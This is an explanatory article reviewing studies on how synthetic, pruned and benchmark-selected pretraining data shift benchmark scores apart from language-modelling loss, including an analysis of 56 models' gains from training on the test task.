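Measuring gpt-oss's loss on web text would test its resemblance to Phi more directly. Phi-1.5 predicted ordinary text much worse than an older model of the same size, and if gpt-oss was pretrained mainly on synthetic text, its base model should show a similar weakness. But OpenAI released the models only after reinforcement learning and chat training, which also change how well a model predicts web pages, so a high loss in the released versions would be hard to trace to the pretraining data.

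## Controlled pretraining experiments with synthetic and benchmark-selected text

Phi and gpt-oss differ from rival models in many ways besides their pretraining text, so experiments that change only the text show its effect more clearly. Few of these experiments report both loss on general text and benchmark scores, so the two measurements often have to come from separate studies.

### Web pages, rewritten pages and generated textbooks

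In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their baseline was unfiltered English text from Common Crawl, and they used a small language model, Mistral 7B, to turn samples of it into three kinds of synthetic text.

One sample page advertised an intercooler (a part that cools the air entering an engine) for old Porsches. Mistral rewrote it as a Wikipedia-style article and as a list of questions and answers. Some of the answers were nonsense. For example, the answer to a question about the standard part's cooling area was that it had "100% more cooling area than the stock unit", but the stock unit is the standard part.

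To make a textbook, Mistral generated an outline for a ten-chapter book from a web page, then generated each chapter from the outline alone, often with exercises and answers. One outline was for a book about the Baltimore Orioles' spring training. The topics came from web pages, whereas Microsoft chose the 20,000 topics behind phi-1.5, so this experiment tests textbook style more than well-chosen subjects.

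The researchers measured loss on 14 kinds of English text from The Pile and on a set of Wikipedia articles. The Pile texts included court opinions, patents, medical papers, novels and film subtitles, and only two of the 14 were general collections of web pages. This is a broader measure than web-text loss. The results for models with 1 billion parameters were:

| Training text | Loss compared with web text alone |
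|---|---|
| Rewritten articles only | About the same |
| Questions and answers only | About the same |
| One-third or two-thirds rewritten text of either kind, the rest web text | Lower |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web text | Lower after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web text | Higher |
| Textbooks only | Much higher |

At larger data budgets, models trained on data that was one-third rewritten text reached a given loss with a fifth to a tenth of the tokens needed by models trained only on web text. Loss falls slowly as data is added, so even a modest drop in loss takes many more tokens.

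Kang and colleagues criticize textbook-style data more strongly than these results justify. They conclude that it often makes models worse even when most of the mixture is natural text, and they connect this with model collapse, the deterioration that some theories predict when models train on other models' output. Textbook-style data did make models worse in short training runs and when it made up two-thirds of the mixture, but the mixture with one-third textbooks eventually beat web text. Its advantage seemed to shrink in larger models trained on a fixed 50 billion tokens.

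They also estimated each dataset's loss floor, the counterpart of E in the Chinchilla formula. The estimate was lower for textbooks alone than for web text alone, even though the textbook models did much worse in practice. Brandfonbrener and colleagues warned that such estimates are fragile, so this result is weak evidence.

To find the best proportions, the researchers trained about 400 more models with ten shares of synthetic text. For rewritten articles, about 30% worked best at every scale. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% to about 30% as the models and datasets grew. For textbooks, the best share was often under 5% in small runs and rose with scale, but generally stayed below the share for rewritten text. The 30% figure is approximate because none of the ten shares they tried was between 20% and 50%.

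Similarity to the test texts didn't explain which mixtures worked. Common Crawl matched the word frequencies of the test texts more closely than any synthetic dataset did, yet adding synthetic text lowered the loss. Kang and colleagues suggest that the best mixtures balance the variety of web pages against the cleaner writing of synthetic text.

Some of the highest losses came from tokens such as the double line break, the Danish word "hvor" and the Turkish word "dön", which are common in the test texts but rare in some of the training sets. Layout and stray foreign words can therefore raise a model's loss, though English benchmarks hardly test them. This could explain some of phi-1.5's high perplexity on The Pile.

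These results also help estimate the loss of phi-1.5-web, which the phi-1.5 report omits. About half of that model's English training text was synthetic and half came from the web, a proportion between those of the mixture that beat web text and the mixture that lost to it. Its loss was therefore probably close to that of phi-1.5-web-only. If so, its large gains on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande were a clear case of benchmark scores improving without a similar improvement in loss. This inference is rough because Microsoft used other topics, another generator and filtered web pages.

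### Benchmark scores for similar mixtures

Kang and colleagues did not report benchmark scores, which they name as a limitation. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025) reports scores for similar mixtures. DatologyAI sells data curation, and the paper introduces BeyondWeb, a method for generating synthetic text that is part of its product. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of each dataset, and models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens.

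Each rival synthetic dataset made up 40% of its mixture, and the other 60% came from RedPajama, a web dataset with little filtering. One rival was a set of web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and another was Cosmopedia, an open collection of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories. DatologyAI averaged the scores over 14 benchmarks. The next table shows the changes for its 1-billion-parameter models alongside the loss results from the other study.

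| Synthetic part of the mixture | Loss compared with web text alone (Kang and colleagues, one-third synthetic) | Average score compared with web text alone (DatologyAI, 40% synthetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages rewritten as questions and answers | Lower | +1.8 points |
| Generated textbooks and similar text | Lower after about 20 billion tokens | +1.5 points |

For these moderate mixtures of synthetic and web text, loss and benchmark scores seem to improve together. A dataset made entirely of textbooks gives a much higher loss, but high benchmark scores are still possible, as with phi-1.5, which was trained almost entirely on synthetic English. Synthetic text separates loss from benchmark scores most clearly when it replaces web text instead of supplementing it.

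BeyondWeb did better than either rival. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb averaged 57.4%, compared with 50.7% for RedPajama alone. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 63.7%, 7.1 points above RedPajama, and matched RedPajama's final score after 23 billion of the 180 billion tokens. DatologyAI scored multiple-choice questions in cloze form, so practice at choosing answer letters can't explain the gain.

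It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the rewriting, because DatologyAI started from carefully selected web pages, while the rival question-and-answer dataset started from ordinary RedPajama pages. The company also ran the comparison of its own product. An independent test would need to give every rewriting method the same pages.

### Is this what happened with phi-1.5?

The Cosmopedia experiment resembles Microsoft's comparison of phi-1.5-web with phi-1.5-web-only. Both used models with about 1 billion parameters and a training mixture that was 40% new synthetic text, but the gains appeared on different tests.

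| Benchmark | Change with Microsoft's synthetic text | Change with Cosmopedia | Change with BeyondWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | +13.6 | −0.8 | +2.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | +12.0 | +4.6 | +12.0 |
| SIQA | +11.6 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| BoolQ | +9.6 | −0.3 | +8.3 |
| ARC-Easy | +9.5 | +6.9 | +14.8 |
| OpenBookQA | +8.6 | +1.8 | +3.9 |
| MMLU | +7.0 | +1.3 | +4.0 |
| PIQA | +2.7 | +2.0 | +3.7 |
| HellaSwag | +0.6 | +3.8 | +4.3 |

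Training on Cosmopedia had the opposite effect to training on Microsoft's text, raising HellaSwag scores by nearly four points without improving WinoGrande scores. Results were similar for models with 3 billion parameters. Training on textbooks therefore doesn't generally produce large gains on WinoGrande and SIQA. Something about Microsoft's topics, exercises or generator suited those tests, which partly supports Pratyush Maini's suspicion that the choice of topics mattered.

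The comparison isn't exact because the two teams used different web pages and prompts, and Microsoft's mixture also included phi-1's code data. Cosmopedia has only about 27 billion tokens, so the 1-billion-parameter model must have trained on it about 15 times.

The phi-1.5 results also did not show whether a model gains from the style of synthetic text or from the knowledge of the stronger model that wrote it. DatologyAI found that simple summaries of web pages worked as well as Cosmopedia. A summary adds no facts to the page, so the benefit may come mainly from having more information per token.

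Experiments with larger generators had similar results. Kang and colleagues had versions of Llama 3 with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters rewrite the same pages. Training on text from the 8-billion version gave a lower loss than training on text from the 3-billion version. Text from the 70-billion version was no better than text from the 8-billion version, and for rewritten articles it was consistently worse. DatologyAI found little improvement from generators larger than 3 billion parameters. But a strong generator could still have mattered for phi-1.5, because a model that writes a textbook from scratch has to supply the facts, which a model rewriting a page can take from the page.

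### Original pages against rewritten ones

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025), an Apple study of data selection, provides a more direct comparison. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset contains original web pages and rewritten versions of them. The researchers trained one model with about 7 billion parameters on each part, for about 140 billion tokens. LAMBADA, in the second-to-last row, asks a model to predict the final word of a passage.

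| Benchmark | Original pages | Rewritten pages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28.8% | 55.4% | +26.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.7% | 49.6% | +8.9 |
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 38.7% | +6.2 |
| WinoGrande | 67.1% | 67.6% | +0.5 |
| HellaSwag | 56.3% | 55.9% | −0.4 |
| LAMBADA | 67.2% | 62.8% | −4.4 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 55.6% | 60.6% | +5.0 |

The fall on LAMBADA is much larger than the variation between repeated runs of a similar model, which was only about half a point. LAMBADA is the benchmark most like ordinary next-word prediction. The model trained on rewritten pages therefore got better at exam questions but worse at continuing a passage. This would be expected if benchmark scores were separating from language-modelling loss, although LAMBADA doesn't measure loss on web text.

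The MMLU gain may overstate the benefit of training on rewritten pages. The model trained on original pages scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because it couldn't yet handle the multiple-choice format. Some of the rewritten pages were in question-and-answer form, so the model trained on them could have learned the format there.

Nvidia also rewrote the best pages in five styles and the worst pages once, so the rewritten text contains a larger share of material from good pages. Part of its advantage must come from this selection.

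### Pruning that raised loss and improved scores

*Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest case of benchmark scores separating from language-modelling loss without synthetic text, because it measured general-text loss and task scores for the same models. It tested whether a small model could pick out good training documents for a larger one.

They trained a reference model with 125 million parameters on a random part of a dataset and calculated its perplexity on each remaining document. Documents with low perplexity, such as boilerplate, are easy to predict, while those with high perplexity are unusual, difficult or garbled. They then kept half of the documents and trained a larger model on them.

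The experiments used two datasets, The Pile and Dolma. The Pile is a curated mixture with only about 16% general web pages, while about 81% of Dolma comes from Common Crawl. Selecting the half of the text with the highest perplexity worked best for The Pile, while selecting the middle half by perplexity worked best for Dolma.

The task score is an average over 33 tasks, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero:

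adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance).

A model that gets 40% on four-option questions therefore scores (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 20%. The table below shows results for models with 1 billion parameters. The loss column gives the natural logarithm of the reported perplexity on held-out text from the original, unpruned dataset.

| Dataset | Documents kept | Perplexity | Loss (nats per token) | Average task score |
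|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | All | 7.83 | 2.06 | 13.73% |
| The Pile | Highest-perplexity half | 8.51 | 2.14 | 15.62% |
| Dolma | All | 13.53 | 2.60 | 13.84% |
| Dolma | Middle half | 14.33 | 2.66 | 15.35% |

On both datasets, pruning made the model worse at predicting general text and better at the tasks. The loss on The Pile rose by about 4%. Under the compute exponent of Kaplan and colleagues, cutting compute by more than half would raise loss by roughly the same amount. But the pruned model reached the baseline's final task score in about three-quarters of the training steps.

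The result for The Pile is weaker evidence about web-text loss. Pruning nearly doubled the share of web pages and cut the shares of computer code and scientific papers by at least two-thirds, so the pruned model's average loss on The Pile was bound to be worse. Its loss on web pages alone might well have improved. This case resembles the invented Model C.

The same objection is weaker for Dolma. Most of Dolma is web text, and pruning raised that share, yet the loss still went up. It probably rose because the held-out text included very easy and very odd documents, which the pruned model had not trained on.

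Scores didn't improve in every category. In the 1-billion-parameter models trained on The Pile, language understanding rose by 5.1 points and world knowledge by 2.7, but reading comprehension and symbolic problem solving (tasks such as arithmetic and logic) fell slightly. With 3 billion parameters, the symbolic score fell from 4.9% to 2.9%. This drop is consistent with the loss of code and scientific papers from the training data, though the scores were very low to begin with.

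Ankner and colleagues tried several pruning rules and kept the ones that gave the best task scores. This is a mild form of training on the test task, although they didn't use benchmark questions to choose documents. The best rule differed between datasets, and a rule that helps with one can do harm with another. The rules they chose using 1-billion-parameter models also raised scores at 3 billion parameters, by 2.0 points for models trained on The Pile and 0.6 for those trained on Dolma.

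The choice of measure had already affected conclusions about pruning. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023) judged pruned datasets by the final model's perplexity. They found that larger reference models chose better documents, with a 52-billion-parameter model giving 2.2% better perplexity than a 124-million-parameter one. Ankner and colleagues judged them by task performance and found that a reference model of about 124 million parameters was enough to produce a clear gain.

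### Choosing web pages by their likeness to a benchmark

The most explicit form of benchmark-directed selection is the main subject of the study by Mizrahi and colleagues. Developers of web filters usually try a rule, look at benchmark scores and adjust the rule. The researchers wanted to see what would happen if they made the benchmark the target from the start. Their method, called benchmark-targeted ranking or BETR, has four steps:

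1. Take a sample of 10 million web documents and the training examples of the chosen benchmarks. Use a small model to represent each text as a list of numbers, as phi-1's developers did to compare programs.
2. For each benchmark example, rank the sampled documents from most to least similar.
3. Give each document a score based on its best rank for any example.
4. Train a fast classifier to recognise the top tenth of the sample, run it over the whole web collection, and keep the best documents until they make up 10% of the tokens.

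In symbols, the score of document j is

S_j = maxᵢ v(r_ij),

where r_ij is its rank for benchmark example i, and v is any function that gives better ranks a higher value, such as 1/r. A document that comes 5th for one question about photosynthesis beats a document that comes 1,000th for every question. This choice mattered a lot. Rewarding the best match gave an average score of 62.2%, while rewarding a document's average similarity to all the examples gave 58.2%.

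The benchmarks supplied over 14,000 examples. To reach the top tenth, a document had to be among the roughly 200 documents nearest to at least one example. Even the best matches were only moderately similar to the examples, so the method mostly finds pages on the same subjects and in similar language, not copies of the questions.

The researchers also checked directly for leaked questions. In one of their two web collections, they removed passages that shared runs of words with the tests. The average score was 62.3% with this cleaning and 62.5% without it. Targeting the test questions instead of the training examples also made almost no difference. The cleaning could have missed paraphrased questions, but these results still make contamination an unlikely explanation for the gain.

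### The compute saving, and what it leaves out

Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models to compare BETR with other filters. They targeted ten standard benchmarks with BETR, including MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, TriviaQA and both ARC sets. They report compute multipliers, where a multiplier of 2 over another method means reaching the same score with half the compute.

On those ten benchmarks, BETR had a multiplier of 4.7 over unfiltered web text. Its multiplier over DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter, was 1.8 on one web collection and 2.5 on the other. DCLM-Baseline favours pages that resemble popular explanations on Reddit and answers in a synthetic instruction dataset. Its developers chose that combination by testing candidates on benchmarks, so the filter was already indirectly aimed at tests of this kind.

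The saving varied greatly between benchmarks. On Nemotron-CC, the multiplier over unfiltered text was 10.4 for ARC-Easy, 5.2 for MMLU (scored in cloze form) and 1.8 for WinoGrande. The researchers suggest that the facts needed for a science test are concentrated in particular documents, while the language skill that WinoGrande tests is spread across ordinary text.

They compared the datasets by loss on the correct answers rather than training loss, because easy text gives a low training loss whether or not it is useful. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy. Each dataset needed its own curve, because models trained on differently filtered text reached different accuracies at the same loss on the answers. Brandfonbrener and colleagues, however, had found that this relationship was roughly constant across their six datasets. So changing the training text can sometimes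 weaken even the link between accuracy and loss on the benchmark's own answers.

This leaves the effect on web-text loss unmeasured. Keeping only a tenth of a web collection probably raises loss on the discarded text, as pruning did in Ankner and colleagues' experiments. If so, BETR would be another case where benchmark scores and language-modelling loss separate.

Using BETR to select pages for one benchmark at a time shows how strongly those pages affect a model. These scores are for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens.

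| Benchmark used for selection | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 72.3% | 56.1% | 27.4% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 81.1% | 58.4% | 48.1% | 25.7% | 58.1% |
| HellaSwag | 74.1% | 61.5% | 28.7% | 15.6% | 54.1% |
| MMLU | 78.6% | 50.8% | 53.0% | 25.3% | 56.9% |
| TriviaQA | 76.6% | 50.4% | 42.2% | 48.8% | 58.7% |
| All ten | 79.7% | 59.9% | 48.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

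Each model did best on the benchmark used to select its training data. Selecting for ARC-Easy also raised the MMLU score by about 20 points, so the model had learned something useful beyond ARC-Easy. But selecting for HellaSwag cut the TriviaQA score by more than half, so publishing only the HellaSwag score would give a very misleading picture of that model.

### Results on benchmarks that were not targeted

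Selecting pages for all ten benchmarks avoided most of these trade-offs among them. To see whether the gains extended beyond the ten, the researchers tested models trained for longer, with 1.4 trillion tokens each, on 39 other benchmarks. They also did the reverse, selecting pages for the 39 and testing on the ten.

| Web collection | Selection | Average on the ten | Average on the other 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
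| DCLM-RefinedWeb | Unfiltered | 63.3% | 44.2% |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | DCLM-Baseline | 64.8% | 46.3% |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| Nemotron-CC | Unfiltered | 64.9% | 45.0% |
| Nemotron-CC | DCLM-Baseline | 65.9% | 50.4% |
| Nemotron-CC | BETR aimed at the ten | 67.5% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-CC | BETR aimed at the 39 | 66.6% | 50.6% |

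Selecting DCLM-RefinedWeb text for the ten benchmarks raised their average by 3.2 points and left the average on the other 39 unchanged. Among those 39, language understanding improved by 3.5 points and symbolic problem solving fell by 1.7. The selection seems to have prepared the model narrowly for the ten benchmarks, even though they cover several kinds of knowledge and reasoning.

On Nemotron-CC, by contrast, selecting for the ten benchmarks raised the average on the other 39 by 3.5 points, slightly more than it raised the targeted average. Much of that gain must reflect broader skill, or at least skills shared by the two sets of tests. On the untargeted tests, the selected data still scored about two points below DCLM-Baseline, which uses a more general filter, so the extra success on the ten involved a trade-off.

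Selecting data for the 39 benchmarks worked better as a general method, matching or beating DCLM-Baseline on the ten held-out tests. Selecting for one benchmark or five made little difference to the held-out scores, which began to improve only as more benchmarks were added.

However, the 39 benchmarks are fairly similar to the ten. They include BoolQ, CommonsenseQA and many other sets of short questions with fixed answers, so a gain on the ten doesn't establish a gain in writing or long pieces of work. Scores also didn't improve on all ten. On HellaSwag, the model trained on filtered DCLM-RefinedWeb text scored 58.3%, compared with 60.5% for the one trained on unfiltered text, and it did slightly worse on PIQA too.

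How well strict selection works also depends on compute. On Nemotron-CC, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ operations, but the best share rose to 30% at around 10²³. Larger models seem able to learn from a wider range of pages, while smaller ones benefit more from having relevant text selected for them. The trend was weaker on DCLM-RefinedWeb and in models of fixed size. If it continues, strict filtering should separate benchmark scores from language-modelling loss less in the largest models.

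### Adding benchmark training sets to Llama 3

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's Llama Team (2024) tested adding the GSM8K and MATH training sets to the data for annealing, a late stage of pretraining in which parameter updates gradually shrink to zero.

| Model | Improvement on GSM8K | Improvement on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3 405B | Negligible | Negligible |

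Meta doesn't specify whether the percentages are percentage points or relative increases. The GSM8K gain is large either way and is consistent with the idea that small models benefit most from targeted text. Meta concludes that the 405-billion-parameter model didn't need training on these particular problems because it was already good enough at reasoning and at learning from examples in the prompt.

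A simpler explanation for GSM8K is that the large model had little room to improve. After further tuning, the 405B model scored 96.8% on GSM8K. But it scored only 73.8% on MATH, so this explanation is less convincing for why the MATH training set didn't help.

The 8B result probably includes more than the effect of the two training sets, because Meta compares the annealed model with the pretrained model, and annealing on other good code and mathematics text also raised benchmark scores. A cleaner test would anneal two copies of the model, with the benchmark training sets in only one. Meta doesn't report loss for this experiment. Two small sets of maths problems would probably change web-text loss very little, so any benchmark gain they caused in the 8B model would be decoupling, whether it came from better arithmetic or from familiarity with the questions' style.

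Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of the annealing data for its released models so that the models' scores would better reflect performance on unfamiliar tasks. Benchmarks still influenced the choice of the main pretraining mixture, because the Llama Team trained a larger model on a candidate mixture and tested it on several key benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' definition of training on the test task includes choosing a mixture this way.

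## Training on the test task: a comparison of 56 models

In a 2025 ICLR paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much training on the test task had raised the scores of public models. Few developers publish their pretraining data, and retraining dozens of models on identical data would have cost too much. The researchers instead gave every model the same extra training on the test task and checked which ones still scored higher.

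### Dividing the models at November 2023

The study covers 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The oldest is GPT-J, from March 2021, and the newest are Alibaba's Qwen 2 models, from June 2024. The researchers included only models whose number of training tokens was known and whose technical reports didn't mention fine-tuning. They used the token count to estimate each model's training compute as 6ND, or six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. They tested the models on MMLU in multiple-choice form and on GSM8K, with five solved examples in each prompt.

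From late 2023, developers began to report practices that could amount to training on the test task. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo mixed instruction data (example requests with suitable responses) into pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's training text to look more like question answering. Google, like Meta, used benchmark scores to choose a data mixture, in this case for Gemma. The researchers therefore compared models trained before November 2023 with those trained after it.

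The date is only a proxy for how much a model was trained on the test task, which nobody outside the companies could measure. Some newer models may have had little of this training, and some older ones a good deal.

### Comparing models at equal compute

Newer models also tend to have more compute, so a simple comparison of average scores would be unfair. The researchers fitted this equation to each benchmark:

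A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The model's accuracy, from 0 to 1 |
| C | Its pretraining compute |
| c_e | The level of log C at which scores start to rise above chance |
| α | The gain in accuracy for each further unit of log C |
| N | 1 if the model's training came after November 2023, otherwise 0 |
| θ | The average extra accuracy of newer models at equal compute |
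| r | The accuracy expected from guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU and about 0 on GSM8K |
| ε | Random error |

The "max" keeps the predicted score of a very small older model at chance, where it would otherwise fall below it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the logarithm is base 10, c_e is 22 and α is 0.15. An older model with 10²³ operations of compute is one unit above the threshold, so its predicted MMLU accuracy is 0.15 + 0.25, or 40%. If θ is 0.073, a newer model with the same compute should score 47.3%.

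θ works like the residual used to define decoupling, averaged over the newer models. Because compute takes the place of web-text loss, θ also includes any benefit from reaching a lower loss with the same compute. The equation assumes that newer models lead by the same number of points at every scale, which is a simplification.

Newer models scored 7.3 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. Both gaps remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for similarities between models in the same family.

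### The same practice for every model

To prepare the models for MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned them on a training set that comes with the benchmark. It contains about 100,000 questions, or 30 million tokens, from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they fine-tuned the models on two collections of maths problems, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, which together contain about 600,000 examples, or 200 million tokens.

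Each model trained on its practice data three times. Even the maths practice, about 600 million tokens counting repeats, equalled 0.03% of the 2 trillion tokens used to pretrain Llama 2.

The first two rows of the table show the main result. The other two are from a check that used only older models. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Groups compared | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
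| Newer and older models, after the same practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| Those two groups after further practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After the same training on the test task, newer and older models with equal compute scored almost the same. The remaining half-point gaps were not statistically significant, and on MMLU the older models were slightly ahead. Many older models rose from chance to well above it, while the newer models gained fairly little. This pattern is expected if the newer models had already been trained on the task.

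Fine-tuning can also damage a model if each update changes the parameters too much. The usual settings lowered the scores of the Qwen 2 models and four other newer models, including Llama 3 8B, so the researchers used smaller updates for them. They also repeated the MMLU comparison in a way that favored the newer models, using the best of five update sizes for each of them but keeping the older models' settings unchanged. This moved the newer models only from half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead, so poor settings don't explain why their lead disappeared.

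The result doesn't depend on the exact cutoff date either. When the models were divided at September 2023 or January 2024, the original gaps were 5.6 to 7.4 points on MMLU and about 15 points on GSM8K. Giving all the models the same training on the test task reduced every gap to 1.4 points or less.

Another comparison grouped the models by training language rather than by date. Models trained on both English and Chinese scored 9.2 points higher on MMLU and 12.5 points higher on GSM8K than models trained mainly on English. Equal training on the test task cut both gaps to about one point. The bilingual group included several older models, such as Baichuan 2, and the English group included newer ones, such as Llama 3. The language and date groupings still overlap considerably, so this check is only partly independent of the comparison by date.

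The researchers found a similar pattern in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. Newer models led older ones by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K before the extra training, and by 0.1 and 2.7 points after it.

### Recreating the gap with older models

If practice caused the newer models' lead, it should give older models a similar one. To test this, the researchers took the older models trained with at least as much compute as the smallest newer model. They left one copy of each unchanged and fine-tuned another with a single pass through the practice data.

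The copies trained on the test task led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' actual lead. This makes sense because some of the newer models may not have trained on the task, whereas all the copies had. When the researchers then trained both groups further on the task, the gap almost vanished.

A classifier given only each model's compute and score could tell newer models from older ones 64.6% of the time on MMLU and 73.9% on GSM8K, where guessing would give 50%. After the older models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, the classifier's accuracy was only about 52% on either benchmark. But with 56 models and two numbers for each, a classifier could easily miss a moderate difference.

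These experiments show that training on the test task can by itself produce a lead of the observed size, but they don't rule out another cause for the newer models' lead. Better pretraining text might also raise MMLU scores by seven points, and changing the test format helps to distinguish that effect from the effect of training on multiple-choice questions.

### The same questions with and without letters

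ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag usually use a cloze format, so the model doesn't have to choose a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored the 56 models in that format, then rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style with four lettered options. They also converted MMLU's questions to cloze form. The table shows the gap between newer and older models at equal compute.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
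|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

None of the gaps under two points was statistically significant. (The multiple-choice gap for MMLU was 7.3 points in the main comparison and 6.8 in this one.)

On ARC-Challenge, newer and older models did equally well in cloze form, which tests whether a model gives the correct answer a high probability. When the same questions were given with lettered answer choices, the newer models scored 12 points higher. They can't have known much more science, since that would have raised their cloze scores too.

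Memorised test questions are also an unlikely explanation. A model that had memorised a question and its answer should give the answer's words a higher probability, which would raise its cloze score, but the newer models had no advantage in cloze score on any of the three benchmarks. Further evidence against memorisation is that fine-tuning on the MMLU practice set removed the gap on HellaSwag, whose everyday descriptions are very different from exam questions.

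A leak could still be hard to detect in cloze form if the leaked copies listed the options and gave only the letter of the answer, because a model could memorise "B" without linking the question to the words of option B. This might happen with MMLU, which developers normally use in multiple-choice form, but it is less plausible for HellaSwag, whose standard form has no letters.

The cloze test also has weaknesses. Some MMLU questions ask which of several statements is true, and these make little sense without the list. Cloze scores on MMLU are closer together than multiple-choice scores, so a real difference in knowledge would look smaller. But cloze scores on ARC-Challenge varied widely with compute, and the gap there was only 0.1 points.

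Other research also suggests that models learn facts and answer formats separately. Gu and colleagues found that a model's cloze score on MMLU rose long before its multiple-choice score. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports a similar order in another model's training. The model became competent at completing factual statements after 70,000 training steps, at open questions after 85,000, and at multiple choice after 99,000. It needed 868,000 steps for a negated form of multiple choice.

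Familiarity with the format is therefore the best explanation for the newer models' lead on MMLU. The evidence for GSM8K is weaker because it has no answer options to remove, so nobody can run the same check. Leaked questions probably don't explain most of the 19-point gap, since the largest drop on GSM1k's new problems was about 8 points and most were much smaller. But the newer models may have been better at arithmetic, more used to writing out solutions, or both.

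### Gaps that survived on harder tests

In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks on its public leaderboard with harder ones, partly because of concern about contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested their 56 models on five of the new benchmarks. The five included MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question; MuSR, which tests reasoning; and MATH Level 5, which contains the hardest problems in MATH. They used the models they had already fine-tuned and collected no new practice data.

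| Benchmark | Gap as released | Gap after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The GPQA and MuSR results suggest that practice can raise a score without any leak. GPQA's developers restrict access to its questions, and MuSR was fairly new. Newer models still had a significant lead on both, and giving all models equal practice removed it. However, these leads were small, and many models scored only a little above guessing on GPQA.

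On MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, a significant gap remained after practice. The researchers suspect that their practice data didn't match these tests well enough. Most of the practice questions had four options, so the models had little experience of answering "F" or "G". When the researchers randomly removed six wrong options from every MMLU-Pro question, the gap was 4.9 points before practice and 1.6 points after, and the remaining gap was no longer significant. MATH uses far more mathematical notation than the maths practice data, but they didn't run a similar check for it.

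Training that didn't match the benchmark is a reasonable explanation for the remaining gap on MMLU-Pro. But this explanation also makes the method harder to prove wrong, because any remaining gap might be due to unsuitable training. On MATH Level 5, a remaining gap could just as well mean that newer models had become better at difficult mathematics.

### Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5

The adjustment can change which family of models looks best. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared three families whose training data probably contained very different amounts of material resembling the tests. EleutherAI trained Pythia on The Pile, which is unlikely to contain much. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on web text, which may contain more. Alibaba deliberately included instruction data in Qwen 1.5's pretraining.

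As released, Qwen 1.5 models scored higher than both other families at comparable compute. Every Pythia model scored about as well as guessing, so building a larger one seemed pointless. After all three families received the same fine-tuning, their scores rose with compute along nearly the same line.

This helps to explain why the earlier Qwen models studied by Huang and colleagues scored well above the line relating mathematics scores to loss. Huang and colleagues found signs that benchmark questions had leaked into those models' training data. Fine-tuning removed Qwen 1.5's lead, which suggests that legitimate training on the test task may also have raised the earlier models' scores, although it doesn't rule out contamination.

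Across all 56 models, the adjustment changed a model's MMLU rank by 4.8 places on average and 16 at most. A developer who picks a base model for fine-tuning by looking only at published scores could therefore choose badly.

### How much progress was left

The researchers also estimated how much the best models had improved. They drew one line through the highest scores that older models had achieved at each level of compute, and a second through the highest scores of older and newer models combined. The area between the lines measures the improvement.

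| Benchmark | Area as released | Area after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| GSM8K | 0.42 | 0.08 |

They describe this as a sixfold reduction, which is correct for MMLU, but the reduction for GSM8K is about fivefold. Both figures cover only the seven months or so to June 2024.

Measuring progress by pretraining compute also leaves out an important improvement, the reduction in compute needed to run a model. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B had similar pretraining compute, about 7 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ operations, and similar scores. But Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters, so it takes far less compute to run.

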